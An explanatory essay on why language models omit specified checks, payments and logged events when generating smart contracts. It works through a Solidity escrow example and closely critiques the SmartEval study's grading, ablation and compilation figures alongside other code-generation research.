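# Why language models leave out specified obligations when they write complex programs in one pass

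## What a specification requires and what one-pass generation means

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can write a whole program from a description in ordinary language, called the specification. A logic omission is something the specification requires but the code lacks, such as a check, a payment or a change of status. The rest of the code often looks complete, with every function present and correctly named. *SmartEval* (Goel, Capponi and colleagues, 2026) examined 9,000 generated programs and found that logic omissions were the most common fault among the weaker ones.

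Those programs were smart contracts, as are many of the programs in research on this fault. Their specifications state the rules in enough detail for a reader to count them.

### Smart contracts

A blockchain is a ledger that can only be added to, and many computers keep identical copies of it. A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain together with its data. It runs only when someone sends a transaction that calls one of its public functions (Delvecchio, Fantazzini and colleagues, 2026, *SolBehave*). The transaction either succeeds, which makes its changes permanent, or reverts, which undoes them. A running contract may also emit events, which are log entries that outside applications can read. Contracts on the Ethereum blockchain can hold and pay out money, and are usually written in Solidity.

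Nobody can edit a smart contract's code after deployment. *Upgrading smart contracts*, a page of Ethereum's official documentation, describes workarounds. Developers can deploy a corrected copy, move the data across, redirect every other contract that used the old address and persuade users to switch. Or they can deploy a proxy in advance, a fixed contract that forwards each call to a second, replaceable contract. A proxy makes repairs easier, but it adds complexity, and users have to trust whoever controls the replacement. Neither approach recovers money that has already left the contract. *Designing Secure Ethereum Smart Contracts* (Mavridou and Laszka, 2017) points out that reversing a recorded transaction requires a "hard fork", a change to the ledger that its participants have to agree on.

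### An escrow contract and its 25 obligations

An escrow contract holds a buyer's money until the seller delivers. It is a common teaching example. *Safe Remote Purchases*, a tutorial for Vyper, another contract language, adapts a version from the Solidity documentation that uses safety deposits to keep the parties honest. The version here uses an arbiter instead, and its specification fits in a paragraph.

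The buyer pays the exact price into the contract. When the goods arrive, the buyer confirms delivery and the contract pays the seller. While the contract holds the money, either party may open a dispute, and the arbiter then awards the money to one of them. If a deadline passes without a confirmation or a dispute, the buyer may take the money back. The contract logs every step.

At any moment this contract is in one of four states: Created, Funded, Disputed or Closed. It has five functions.

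| Function | Permitted caller | Required state | Further condition | Payment | New state | Logged event | Obligations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fund | buyer | Created | amount equals the price | none | Funded | Deposited | 5 |
| confirmDelivery | buyer | Funded | none | to the seller | Closed | Delivered | 5 |
| dispute | buyer or seller | Funded | none | none | Disputed | DisputeOpened | 4 |
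| resolve | arbiter | Disputed | none | to the party the arbiter names | Closed | Resolved | 5 |
| refund | buyer | Funded | deadline has passed | to the buyer | Closed | Refunded | 6 |

An obligation is one thing the specification requires the program to do, check or refuse. The table lists 25. Twelve are guards, which are conditions that must hold before a function may act. Five of these concern the caller, five the state, one the exact amount and one the deadline. Eight are side effects, which are lasting results of a call other than its return value. Three of these are payments and five are logged events. The remaining five are state transitions, which are the permitted moves from one named state to another.

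A finite state machine is a list of states with the permitted transitions between them. Mavridou and Laszka define a smart contract as a finite state machine with a set of states S, an initial state, sets of variables, and a transition relation that is a subset of S × G × F × S, where G is the set of guards and F is the set of actions. The refund function is a single entry in that relation. If the contract is in Funded, the caller is the buyer and the deadline has passed, the contract pays the buyer, logs the event and goes to Closed. Mavridou and Laszka also built a tool that turns such entries into Solidity by filling in a template that begins every function with a check of the current state, so the check is always included. A language model has to generate that check itself each time it writes such a function.

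The Mealy machine, a textbook variant of the finite state machine, makes explicit which calls the contract must reject. *Guiding LLM-based Smart Contract Generation with Finite State Machine* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives its transition rule as a function δ: S × X → S, which assigns a next state to every pair of state and input. With four states and five functions to call, the escrow has 20 such pairs. The specification permits five of them. Calls for the other 15 must fail and leave the state unchanged: all five functions in Closed, four in Created, four in Disputed and two in Funded.

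The five state guards produce these 15 refusals, so the refusals don't add to the count of 25. One missing guard can therefore allow several forbidden pairs at once, with very different results. If refund lacked its state guard but kept its deadline, a call in Created or Closed would still revert, because the contract holds no money in those states and the payment would fail. But in Disputed, a buyer could empty the contract while the arbiter was still deciding.

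### A missing line

Here is a refund function with five of its six obligations in place.

```solidity
function refund() external {
    require(msg.sender == buyer, "Only the buyer");
    require(state == State.Funded, "Not funded");
    state = State.Closed;
    emit Refunded(buyer, price);
    (bool ok, ) = buyer.call{value: price}("");
    require(ok, "Payment failed");
}
```

The command `require` tests a condition and reverts the call if the condition is false. According to Solidity's *Expressions and Control Structures*, reverting undoes every change the call has made. The payment uses `call` because Solidity (2025) deprecated the older `transfer` and `send` in version 0.8.31. The payment comes after the change of state because the recipient may be a contract, which could otherwise call `refund` again before the first call had finished.

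By those standards the function is decent code, and it compiles with the usual variable declarations. But it lacks the line `require(block.timestamp > deadline, "Too early");`. Without it, the buyer can take the money back at any time while the contract is Funded, including the day after the seller ships the goods. The seller can prevent this only by opening a dispute first.

The programming language sometimes prevents the harm from an omitted check. Delvecchio and colleagues give the example of a toy vault whose regenerated withdraw function does not check that the account holds enough. This omission corrupts the stored balance only where arithmetic is unchecked, and since version 0.8.0, a Solidity subtraction that falls below zero reverts by default. The language has no such default for a deadline, because the deadline is defined only in the specification.

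### Writing a program token by token

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. *Exploring the Potential of Diffusion Large Language Models in Code Generation* (2025) describes the standard scheme, called autoregressive generation. For a specification X and a program Y consisting of the tokens y₁ to y_L, the probability of the program is a product with one factor per token:

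P(Y | X) = P(y₁ | X) × P(y₂ | y₁, X) × … × P(y_L | y₁, …, y_{L−1}, X)

At each step, the model computes probabilities for the next token from the specification and everything written so far, and the software running the model picks one token and appends it. In ordinary decoding, that token is final. *Beyond the Autoregressive Horizon* (2026), a survey of alternatives, notes that the model can attend to its earlier tokens but cannot revise them when a later constraint appears.

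In the refund function, a model that can only append can still add the deadline check after it has written the payment, because a failed `require` undoes the whole call, including the payment. If the model forgot to declare the `deadline` variable, it can do so later, because Solidity lets a function use a contract variable declared further down the file. Once the model has written the function's closing brace, it can no longer add the check.

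Some models do not write from left to right. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) shows DiffusionGemma, a diffusion model, writing a function's name first, then the central loop, and last the variables and comments above the loop.

### Four ways of generating code

In a direct pass, the model receives the specification and writes the program without getting any feedback on it. *AgentForge* (2026) describes Codex and several later code models as one-shot mappings of this kind, in which failures are not used to correct the code. Goel and colleagues used a single bare call to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, as one of their baselines.

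Reasoning models write out their reasoning, often hidden from the user, before they write the answer. *Think Anywhere in Code Generation* (2026) describes these as two strictly separate phases and proposes letting the model also think between segments of the program. The thinking phase makes the meaning of "one pass" less clear, because a model may use it to list the 25 obligations, draft the refund function, notice that the deadline is missing and draft the function again, all before the first token of the actual program. The model still writes the program itself once, from start to end, without having compiled or tested the drafts.

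A pipeline with a repair loop runs the model inside a fixed procedure, which *Is Three the Magic Number?* (Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues, 2026) defines as a cycle of generating, validating and repairing that stops when the output passes or the attempts run out. What gets repaired depends on what the validator can report. Delvecchio and colleagues, whose models fill in a contract one function at a time, return compiler errors to the model once. Luo and colleagues return compiler errors and the findings of Slither, a tool that scans Solidity for known vulnerability patterns. Neither the compiler nor Slither has the specification, so neither can report that the escrow's refund function should have had a deadline.

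An agent leaves more of the procedure to the model. *To Run or Not to Run* (2026) describes code agents, among them Claude Code, Codex, SWE-agent and OpenHands, as models in a control loop that can search files, edit them and run commands such as a test suite. Kiecker and colleagues observe that agents contain repair loops internally, so the line between an agent and a pipeline is not sharp. It depends mostly on whether the model or a script decides what to run next. The SimpleAgent of Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, is a nearly minimal agent for writing engineering simulation programs. The model has two actions, running Python code and submitting. The harness, the software around the model, accepts a submission only if the most recent run ended without an error. But the model also writes the tests for that run, so if it overlooked an obligation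 in the code, it may well overlook it in the tests too.

Studies use the term "single-pass" loosely for several of these arrangements. Strictly, single-pass generation means writing the whole program once, from start to end, without going back to check or revise it. The single-pass setting of Hamdi and colleagues comes close, since it allows one response with no tools or feedback. However, they ran all 15 models at high reasoning settings, so their results concern one pass after reasoning. *Autoregressive, Yet Revisable* (2026) gives a model special commands for editing code it has already written, but still refers to a single pass. Goel and colleagues suspect that a limit of "single-pass LLM generation" explains the poorer results on complex specifications, but their pipeline first extracts a structured list of requirements, and later audits the contract for security and revises it. Their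 term partly fits, because the loop responds to the severity of security problems and does not send a contract back merely because a listed item is missing. Still, their main results do not measure what a direct pass would do.

### Compiling, scoring well and behaving as specified

The easiest measure to obtain is the compilation rate, the share of generated programs that the compiler accepts. A compiler checks grammar, names and types, so it would accept both the faulty refund function and the correct one.

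A second measure is a judge's score. A person, or more often another language model, reads the code against the specification and marks it on a rubric. Goel and colleagues combine five marks out of 100:

Score = 0.25 × functional completeness + 0.15 × variable fidelity + 0.15 × state machine correctness + 0.35 × business logic fidelity + 0.10 × code quality

A judge can detect a missing deadline, which a compiler cannot, but averaging the scores reduces the effect of such a fault on the total. If a judge took 20 points off business logic for the faulty refund function, the total would fall by only 7, so a contract that scored 88 would drop to 81 and still get a B. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that they did not verify how their contracts behave when run.

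An execution test runs the program and compares its behavior with what the specification requires. A short test of the deadline funds the escrow, calls refund a day early and checks that the call reverts. A suite that calls refund only after the deadline would pass both versions, and more elaborate methods can miss the fault too. Delvecchio and colleagues compare each regenerated contract with its original in three ways, all of which could miss the early refund. Their automatic input search never combines different functions, so the escrow would stay in the Created state, where refund fails in either version. Replaying past transactions would expose the fault only if a buyer had tried to collect early. The third method builds plausible sequences of calls but keeps only those that the original contract accepts, so it would discard any sequence with an early refund, which a correct escrow rejects.

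Saying that a program "behaves as specified" therefore means only that it did so on the calls somebody tried. Testing every permitted pair in the escrow takes seven successful calls on three fresh copies of the contract, because confirmDelivery, dispute and refund each start from Funded and no function returns the contract to Funded from Disputed or Closed. A thorough suite also needs at least 22 calls that should fail: one for each of the 15 forbidden pairs, one from a wrong caller for each function, one with a wrong amount and one early refund.

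## The study of 9,000 generated smart contracts

Goel and colleagues took the counts of logic omissions in *SmartEval* from the remarks of the language model that graded each of the 9,000 contracts. They did not run such a suite on the contracts. *An End-to-End Agentic Pipeline for Smart Contract Translation and Quality Evaluation* (Goel, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reported the same 9,000 contracts in February, three months before *SmartEval*. *SmartEval* adds a comparison with human graders, a check with the Slither scanner and an ablation, which runs a system with some of its parts removed.

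Both versions attribute the omissions to single-pass generation, in which the model loses track of obligations when a specification is long and has many of them. The data supporting this explanation are weaker than the size of the study suggests.

### Where the specifications came from

Goel and colleagues took both the specifications and a set of human-written contracts from FSM-SCG, a dataset that Luo and colleagues built to train models for their own contract-generation method. Luo and colleagues downloaded finished contracts from sites such as Etherscan, which publishes the source code of Ethereum contracts. When several were nearly alike, they kept the most complete ones. They then had GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, write user requirements and a state machine to fit each contract's code. After inspecting the results manually and having GPT-4o score them, they removed inaccurate descriptions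 and incomplete contracts.

Luo and colleagues report that the dataset has about 30,000 entries. Goel and colleagues count 21,976 and used 9,000 of them. Standard tokens make up about 42% of the dataset, and the rest have custom rules for purposes such as crowdsales, voting, staking and escrow. The requirements average 120 words, and the human-written contracts average 85 lines.

GPT-4o wrote each specification by summarizing an existing program, so it had to leave out some of what the code does and may have added things the code does not do. Goel and colleagues call the human-written contracts expert implementations, but Luo and colleagues report nothing about who wrote them.

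### The pipeline

GPT-4o-mini wrote the contracts, audited them, revised them and graded them. OpenAI describes it as a small, low-cost model (*GPT‑4o mini*, 2024), and much stronger models are available now. Goel and colleagues leave tests of other models to future work.

The pipeline calls the model several times with different instructions. In the first call, the model reads the requirements and fills in a structured record of the parties, payments, dates, states, transitions and obligations, copying every name exactly. Goel and colleagues describe the input as natural language, but in an appendix they also have this step copy the state machine that comes with each dataset entry. If it did, the model had much more information than 120 words of text.

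In the next call, the model turns the record into a contract of 150 to 400 lines. The prompt contains twelve rules, two of which would cover the missing deadline in the escrow's refund function. One requires every guarantee in the specification to become executable code, and the other requires time conditions to use `block.timestamp`. According to the February version, the prompt also includes a checklist that the model must complete before finalizing the code.

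The model then audits the contract for eight kinds of security vulnerability and rates the worst one. If the rating is medium or higher, another call rewrites the contract and the audit runs again. After a fixed number of revisions, the contract goes on to grading even if its rating is still medium or higher, although Goel and colleagues call this step a hard gate that blocks unsafe code. The audit rated 4,127 contracts medium or higher before revision, and 1,203 still had that rating afterwards.

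The last call grades the contract using the five marks and weighted formula described earlier. The 9,000 contracts averaged 81.54 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 12.87. Business logic fidelity, which covers obligations, payments, deadlines and conditions, had the lowest average of the five marks, at 76.73. The compiler accepted 7,637 (86.54%) of the 8,824 contracts that Goel and colleagues checked.

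### Lower scores on more complex specifications

Goel and colleagues sorted the contracts by the number of functions and states in the specification.

| Complexity | Contracts | Average score | Compilation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (1–3 functions, 1–2 states) | 3,245 | 87.2 | 94.1% |
| Medium (4–7 functions, 3–4 states) | 4,517 | 81.4 | 86.7% |
| High (8 or more functions, 5 or more states) | 1,229 | 71.8 | 73.2% |

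The escrow contract, with five functions and four states, would be in the medium group. From low to high complexity, the average score falls by 15.4 points and the compilation rate by 20.9 percentage points, mostly between medium and high. This is the study's strongest result, and only a large error would overturn it.

The table's three groups add up to 8,991 contracts, nine short of the total. Weighted by size, they average about 82.2 points and 87.5% compilation, but the reported overall figures are 81.54 and 86.54%. The nine missing contracts cannot explain the difference in scores, because even nine zeros would lower the average only to 82.1. A contract with six functions and two states also fits none of the three group definitions, so Goel and colleagues must have had a rule for mixed cases, but it appears in neither version. These discrepancies are small next to a gap of 15 points,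 but they suggest that the table and the overall figures don't come from exactly the same data.

A bigger limitation is that functions and states rise together in this table, so it doesn't separate the effect of an extra function from that of an extra state. Specifications in the high group presumably also have more obligations, more code and rarer rules. Neither version breaks down the fall in scores by the five marks, so some of it could come from naming or documentation.

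### What the weaker contracts lacked

To find out what went wrong, Goel and colleagues looked at the 2,398 contracts that scored below 80, a grade of C, D or F. According to the counts in the February version, nearly nine in ten of these were C's, so most of the "lower-performing" contracts scored in the seventies, not far below the average.

| Fault | Share | Contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Logic omissions | 35.3% | 847 |
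| State transition errors | 23.4% | 562 |
| Compilation failures | 17.6% | 423 |
| Incomplete financial logic | 13.3% | 318 |
| Access control gaps | 10.3% | 248 |

The counts add up to 2,398, so each contract has a single label, although a weak contract could easily have several faults. The grading model returned a list of critical gaps along with its marks. Goel and colleagues took the labels from this list, which they compared with the compiler's logs. They don't explain how they chose one label for a contract with several gaps.

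The categories also overlap. Goel and colleagues define a logic omission as a missing obligation, condition or side effect. A missing payment and a missing check on the caller both fit that definition, but the first would probably count as incomplete financial logic and the second as an access control gap. Adding those two groups to the logic omissions raises the share from 35% to 59%. Goel and colleagues describe state transition errors as missing transitions and inconsistently enforced guards, so some of these are omissions too. Counting all the state transition errors would raise the share to 82%. The ranking at the top of the table therefore depends on how finely the same kind of fault is divided into categories.

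These figures don't measure how often the pipeline leaves things out. The 847 contracts are 9.4% of the 9,000, but nobody counted omissions in the 6,602 contracts that scored 80 or more. The study's worked example, a staking contract that lets users lock up tokens to earn rewards, scored 87.3, a B, although it lacked a variable from the specification and did not compile. In all, 1,187 contracts failed to compile, but only 423 are labeled as compilation failures, so at least 764 others either have a different label or earned an A or a B.

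### Whether single-pass generation was the cause

Because the pipeline is not strictly single-pass, an omission in a finished contract could have arisen during extraction, writing or revision.

Suppose this pipeline produced the escrow's refund function without its deadline. The model may have overlooked the deadline while filling in the record, so the call that wrote the code worked from a list without it. That would be a failure of reading, and it could happen no matter how many times the model went over the code. The model may instead have recorded the deadline but failed to turn it into a line of Solidity, which is the failure that Goel and colleagues have in mind. Or it may have written the line at first and then removed it in a revision.

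Revision could also plausibly remove a check that the specification requires. The call that revises a contract receives the code and the audit report, but not the specification, and it rewrites the whole contract. One of the eight vulnerabilities in the audit is logic that depends on the block's timestamp, which whoever produces the block can partly control. A correct deadline check could trigger that warning, and deleting the check would clear it. Goel and colleagues report no such case, but they do report that Slither's timestamp warnings were among those that fell most after revision.

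The term "single-pass" still partly fits, because the loop checks only for security problems. It might catch a missing caller check, but most likely not a missing deadline or log entry. For 4,873 contracts, or 54%, the audit found nothing serious enough to start a revision, so the model wrote the code once, after planning. Neither version compares omissions in those contracts with omissions in the revised ones. That comparison would have been informative, though not conclusive, since contracts with security problems may also be the harder ones.

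The ablation might have tested the diagnosis more directly. Goel and colleagues ran the same 300 specifications through five versions of the system.

| Condition | Average score | Standard deviation | Compilation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One raw call with a plain prompt | not scored | not scored | 49.3% |
| Extraction and writing, no audit | 78.98 | 6.55 | 63.3% |
| Full pipeline, revision turned off | 82.64 | 10.31 | 79.3% |
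| Full pipeline, up to one revision | 83.44 | 4.89 | 84.5% |
| Full pipeline, up to two revisions | 83.70 | 5.57 | 85.2% |

The raw call is the only condition in which the model wrote the program directly from the requirements. Its contracts compiled 49.3% of the time, compared with 84.5% for the pipeline with one revision, so the pipeline's extra steps clearly help produce valid Solidity. But Goel and colleagues did not grade the raw-call contracts, so the study does not show how many obligations single-pass generation left out, or whether it left out more than the pipeline did.

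The remaining rows are hard to interpret because Goel and colleagues graded the last three conditions more leniently. In those conditions, the grader gave credit for functions and variables with different names but the same purpose, for simple true-or-false flags in place of a named state, and for partial implementations. The score rises by 3.66 points from the second condition to the third, but some or all of that gain could come from the change in grading.

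The compilation rate does not depend on the grader, yet it rises by 16 points over the same step. This is odd because both conditions extract a record and write the contract from it. The third condition adds an audit, but revision is turned off, so nothing acts on the audit's findings. Goel and colleagues credit "structured generation" for the gain without saying what was structured differently. The difference is too large to be chance with 300 contracts, so the two conditions probably differed in a way the description leaves out.

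Turning revision on adds 0.80 points to the average and cuts the standard deviation by more than half, which Goel and colleagues consider the loop's main benefit. A few contracts that scored zero without revision could account for nearly the whole effect. Three zeros among the 300 contracts would lower an average of 83.44 to 82.61 and raise the standard deviation from 4.89 to about 9.6, close to what the table shows. Zeros did occur in the main run. If this explanation is right, the loop fixed a few contracts that had failed completely and did very little for the rest, which would be consistent with a loop that never checks for missing obligations. Confirming it would require the individual scores.

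### Whether omissions concentrate in complex specifications

Goel and colleagues state that logic omissions and state transition errors are both concentrated in high-complexity specifications, and they cite the table of scores by complexity as evidence. That table lists scores and compilation rates but not fault types, and neither version has a table of fault types by complexity.

In the published totals, the high group has 1,229 contracts. Even if every one of them scored below 80, 1,169 of the weak contracts (49%) would have come from simpler specifications. The two faults together account for 1,409 contracts, 180 more than the high group contains. So a large part of the problem, and quite possibly most of it, arose in specifications with fewer than eight functions.

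That doesn't rule out a higher rate of omissions among complex contracts, which is the more sensible meaning of "concentrated". Suppose, to take an invented figure, that 70% of the high group scored below 80. Then about 1,540 of the 2,398 weak contracts (64%) would be simpler ones. But only about one in five of the simpler contracts would be weak, so a complex contract would be about three and a half times as likely to be weak as a simpler one. The real figure could be higher or lower than 70%, but the high group's average score of 71.8 makes a similar pattern plausible for weak contracts in general. Whether it holds for omissions in particular is unknown.

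In both versions, Goel and colleagues attribute the omissions to "lengthy" specifications, but the requirements average only 120 words. OpenAI states that GPT-4o-mini accepts up to 128,000 tokens at once, so 120 words take up around a thousandth of that limit. The complex specifications are presumably longer than average, but neither version gives their length. The pipeline's instructions, with their twelve rules, forbidden patterns and checklist, are very likely longer than most of the specifications.

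The number of obligations is a more likely explanation than length. The escrow specification has 68 words and 25 obligations. At that density, 120 words would contain more than 40. A short specification can also be hard to implement because it leaves conditions unstated. If GPT-4o described a contract with ten functions in about as many words as one with three, each function got less explanation, and the model writing the code had to guess more of the conditions. Some of what looks like forgetting would then be due to a vague specification. Goel and colleagues did not count obligations or check how clearly the requirements stated them, so the study cannot distinguish forgetting from vague requirements.

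### How reliable the grades are

GPT-4o-mini both wrote the contracts and checked them for omissions, so every number about omissions in this study depends on its grading. If it left out a deadline when writing a contract, it may overlook the same deadline when grading, which would make the count of omissions too low. It may also report omissions that aren't there, for example when a contract implements a rule under an unexpected name, which would inflate the count.

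The instructions for grading add to the uncertainty. Functional completeness has a formula of its own:

M₁ = 50 × (10 × exact + 7 × similar) / (10 × expected) + Q

Here "expected" is the number of functions in the specification, "exact" is how many of them appear under the specified name, and "similar" is how many appear under another name. Q is the score for implementation quality, up to 50 points. Each function can earn 5 points for complete logic, 3 for access control, 2 for logged events and 2 for input checks.

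Taken literally, this formula can give full marks to an escrow without a deadline. Its five functions could earn 60 points for quality, ten more than the maximum. Leaving out the deadline would lose at most the 7 points for logic and input checks in one function, so Q would stay at 50. Renaming `refund` to `reclaim` would lose 3 points. The missing deadline should still lower the business logic mark, but Goel and colleagues publish no comparable formula for that mark, and a language model may not follow such arithmetic closely.

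To show that the model's grades are sound, Goel and colleagues compare them with human grades, but the two averages cover different sets of contracts. Three doctoral students at Columbia University graded 30 randomly chosen contracts with the same rubric, without seeing the model's marks. Their average was 81.88, which is 0.34 points from the model's average of 81.54 over all 9,000 contracts. That small gap is mostly luck, because with a standard deviation of 12.87, the average of 30 random contracts would typically differ from the overall average by about 2.3 points even if the students and the model agreed perfectly on every contract.

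Goel and colleagues do not report whether the model and the students found the same faults in the same contracts, which is what matters for omissions. Researchers usually test a model judge by correlating its ratings with human ratings or by computing an agreement measure such as Cohen's kappa, according to *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026). Average ratings can agree even when individual ratings differ. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), human and model ratings of single chatbot responses correlated at only 0.14 to 0.60, depending on the trait, and agreement improved substantially once the researchers averaged the ratings for each chatbot. Model judges can also miss faults in code. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025), GPT-4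 accepted half of the faulty Java functions, and smaller models did worse.

The students gave marks out of 100 but did not review the fault labels. No human checked the figure of 847 logic omissions.

Slither provides the other outside check. When the audit flagged a type of vulnerability, Slither found a problem of the same type in 79.4% of cases. This agreement supports the security audit but has little bearing on omissions, because Slither does not use the specification. Delvecchio and colleagues point out that static analyzers of this kind also cannot observe how a contract behaves, because they never run it.

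### Why the human-written contracts scored lower

Goel and colleagues had the model grade the human-written contracts too, and the generated ones came out 8.29 points ahead.

| Mark | Weight | Generated | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional completeness | 25% | 84.45 | 77.82 |
| Variable fidelity | 15% | 84.62 | 79.13 |
| State machine correctness | 15% | 83.12 | 70.28 (February) or 79.28 (May) |
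| Business logic fidelity | 35% | 76.73 | 66.41 |
| Code quality | 10% | 83.85 | 75.19 |
| Weighted score | | 81.54 | 73.25 |

The two versions give different state machine scores for human-written code. The state machine difference was the largest in the February table, and Goel and colleagues explained it at some length, but it was the smallest in the May table. Neither score reproduces the total for human-written code. The formula gives 72.63 with a score of 70.28 and 73.98 with a score of 79.28.

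The study attributes the overall gap to language models following specifications literally, while human developers combine functions, save on transaction fees and track a contract's state less explicitly. That is believable, and the rubric rewards literalness by giving more points for exact names. The pipeline's instructions also told the model to copy names exactly, declare its states in a list and log events, so in effect it was told much of what the rubric rewarded before it wrote the code. Under the ablation's more lenient grading, the gap shrank to 6.61 points and human-written code scored 2.45 points higher on state machines, though the ablation used a different and much smaller set of contracts.

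The human-written code was also at a disadvantage, since only 40.7% of it compiled in the ablation sample. Deployed contracts must have compiled at some point, so the low rate probably reflects the code's age. The dataset goes back to Solidity 0.4, and Goel and colleagues used a 0.8 compiler, which rejects a lot of older syntax.

To explain the gap, Goel and colleagues write that "every function name, obligation, and conditional from the specification appears in the code". This claim cannot be right if logic omissions are the most common fault.

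GPT-4o wrote each specification in Luo and colleagues' dataset by describing a human-written contract, so that contract ought to meet its specification almost by definition. Yet the human-written contracts averaged 66.41 for business logic. GPT-4o probably described some obligations that the code did not contain, and the grading model probably took off points for some that were there. The same errors would affect the generated contracts, which can lose points for leaving out an obligation that GPT-4o made up or because the grader overlooked working code. Some of the 847 logic omissions may be errors of this kind, but the published figures do not show how many.

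Goel and colleagues propose execution tests as the next step. They would turn each state machine in the dataset into a test suite much like the one for the escrow. Running the human-written contracts through the same tests first would be a useful precaution, because if one failed, the most likely cause would be an error in GPT-4o's description of it.

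## What the compiler catches and what it misses as functions are added

In *SmartEval*, the compilation rate fell from 94.1% for the simplest specifications to 73.2% for the most complex. This drop does not show that more obligations were omitted, because a compiler does not check a program against its specification, and most of the faults that make it reject a program are unrelated to omitted obligations.

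### Why a program can compile with obligations missing

If one function uses a variable that the contract never declares, the Solidity compiler rejects the whole contract, including the correct functions. Every added function brings more names and types to get right, so larger programs fail to compile more often even if the quality of each function stays the same.

A missing obligation usually doesn't cause a compiler error. If a model includes the deadline check in the escrow's refund function but doesn't declare the `deadline` variable, the contract won't compile, but it will if the model leaves out the deadline entirely. Any one of the escrow's 25 obligations can be deleted from a correct version, along with whatever refers to it, and the contract will still compile, with at most a warning about an unused variable. Omissions can therefore raise the compilation rate, because they leave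 less code that could contain a bad reference.

An omission stops compilation when other code refers to the missing part. *From What to How* (He, Chen and Cao, 2026) gives an example from a Java project about university courses. The model left out `getCourses`, which returns a program's list of courses, although its instructions asked for functions of this kind. Compilation failed only because one of the tests called `getCourses`.

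Most errors that compilers report are mundane. Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026), in *Unreliable in Practice?*, collected 86,726 faulty solutions to programming-contest problems, written by seven models in four languages. Of these, 52,669 did not compile and the rest crashed when run. Undeclared variables, missing imports and mismatched types were common even in the larger models' code. The compilation rate depends on the language as well as the model. The same models attempted the same problems in every language, but 23,416 of the compilation failures were in Rust and only 6,996 in Java, because Rust's compiler enforces stricter rules.

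Nogueira and colleagues also noticed that the code often lacked basic input checks. But they did not study programs that ran and gave wrong answers, because classifying those means working out what the program should have done. Most omissions would be in programs of that kind.

### Compilation rates by contract size

The most detailed figures on size come from Delvecchio and colleagues, who had seven open-weight models rewrite parts of 250 real Ethereum contracts. They started with 8,360 contracts, redeployed them on a private blockchain, and kept the 2,098 that reproduced at least 80% of their own recorded transactions. From these they chose the ones with 1 to 20 functions, not counting constructors and read-only functions.

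They then deleted the body of every function but kept its name, parameters, modifiers and a newly written description. Modifiers are reusable checks that run before the body, such as one that lets only the contract's owner call the function. The model filled in the bodies one at a time and could see the code it had already written. Each model produced ten versions of each contract and had one chance to repair a version that did not compile. After repair, the compilation rate ranged from 26.4% for the weakest model to 92.7% for the strongest.

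To set the limit of 20 functions, Delvecchio and colleagues ran the same procedure on contracts of different sizes, with 360 versions per model in each size group.

| Functions | Average compilation rate | Weakest to strongest model | Generation time per compiling version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 72.4% | 54.2–88.9% | 4 seconds |
| 6–10 | 49.0% | 35.0–69.4% | 13 seconds |
| 11–15 | 43.3% | 24.2–64.2% | 24 seconds |
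| 16–20 | 40.8% | 16.7–70.6% | 41 seconds |
| 21–25 | 27.9% | 3.9–46.4% | 75 seconds |
| 26–30 | 5.8% | 5.6–7.2% | 502 seconds |
| 31–35 | 7.9% | 2.8–14.4% | 415 seconds |
| 36–40 | 12.4% | 2.8–22.8% | 310 seconds |

These models wrote each function in a separate request, yet their average compilation rate fell by more than 30 points between the smallest contracts and those with 16 to 20 functions. The rate can therefore fall without single-pass generation, so the similar fall in *SmartEval* is not evidence that single-pass generation is the cause. Each added function is another chance to make a mistake, and that is enough to explain the fall, though later functions that build on an earlier mistake may add to it.

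Up to 20 functions, the compilation rate falls more slowly than it would if every function had the same independent chance of a compilation error. If a typical contract in the smallest group has three functions, that group's 72.4% compilation rate means each function is free of compilation errors about 90% of the time. At that rate, about 14% of contracts with 18 functions would compile, but 40.8% of contracts in that size group did. Errors probably cluster in some difficult contracts, where a second or third error doesn't lower the compilation rate any further.

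The results for the group with 26 to 30 functions look odd. For six of the seven models, exactly 20 of the 360 versions compiled, and for the seventh, 26 did. If each contract had ten versions, as in the main experiment, the group contained 36 contracts, and 20 versions would be every version of two contracts. The most likely explanation is that two contracts were easy enough for all the models and nearly all the models failed on the other 34. This is an inference, since Delvecchio and colleagues give only the totals.

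It would also mean that the 5.8% figure is weak evidence about the effect of size. At 16 to 20 functions, the strongest model's rate was four times the weakest model's. Adding ten functions could lower every model's rate, but would be very unlikely to make the rates equal. A shared obstacle in those 34 contracts, such as an external dependency that was hard to use correctly, seems a more likely cause. The average rate also rises again in the two largest groups, to 12.4% at 36 to 40 functions, which it should not do if size alone were responsible.

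The rates in the table are not directly comparable with those for the 250 contracts. Of the strongest model's versions of the 250 contracts, 92.7% compiled, which is higher than the best rate in any size group. An overall rate could not exceed the rate in every group if both sets of figures came from the same contracts and settings. The decline up to 25 functions is still large and steady enough to take seriously.

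### How the compiling contracts behaved

Delvecchio and colleagues ran three tests on the contracts that compiled. The strictest was an automatic search that called each function up to 10,000 times, looking for a call on which the new version and the original disagreed. It found no disagreement for 31.4% of the function bodies, with individual models ranging from 2.0% to 35.5%. Weighting the models' rates by how often their contracts compiled gives an average of about 24%, so the 31.4% probably has a different denominator from the per-model rates.

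The remaining 68.6% is not a rate of omission. The search records a disagreement when one version accepts a call that the other rejects, or when the two return different values. A missing guard could cause this, but so could an extra guard, a wrong calculation, or a fault elsewhere in the contract that corrupts data the function reads. The search can also miss omissions, because it does not compare logged events or stored data. A function that failed to log anything could still count as a match.

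The strongest model, Gemma-4-31B, looked much better when tested by replaying real transactions. The input search found disagreements in two-thirds of its functions, but only 2 of its 234 contracts treated any past transaction differently from the original, compared with between 13% and 31% of contracts for the other six models. A contract counted as different if even one of its versions accepted a transaction that the original had rejected, or the reverse.

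Both results for Gemma can be right, because the search tries inputs that ordinary users rarely send. But those inputs are the important ones for testing guards.

Delvecchio and colleagues also compared the events logged during the replays and found no differences that they had not already found by comparing which calls succeeded. This is some evidence that models that handled the replayed calls correctly did not leave out the logging.

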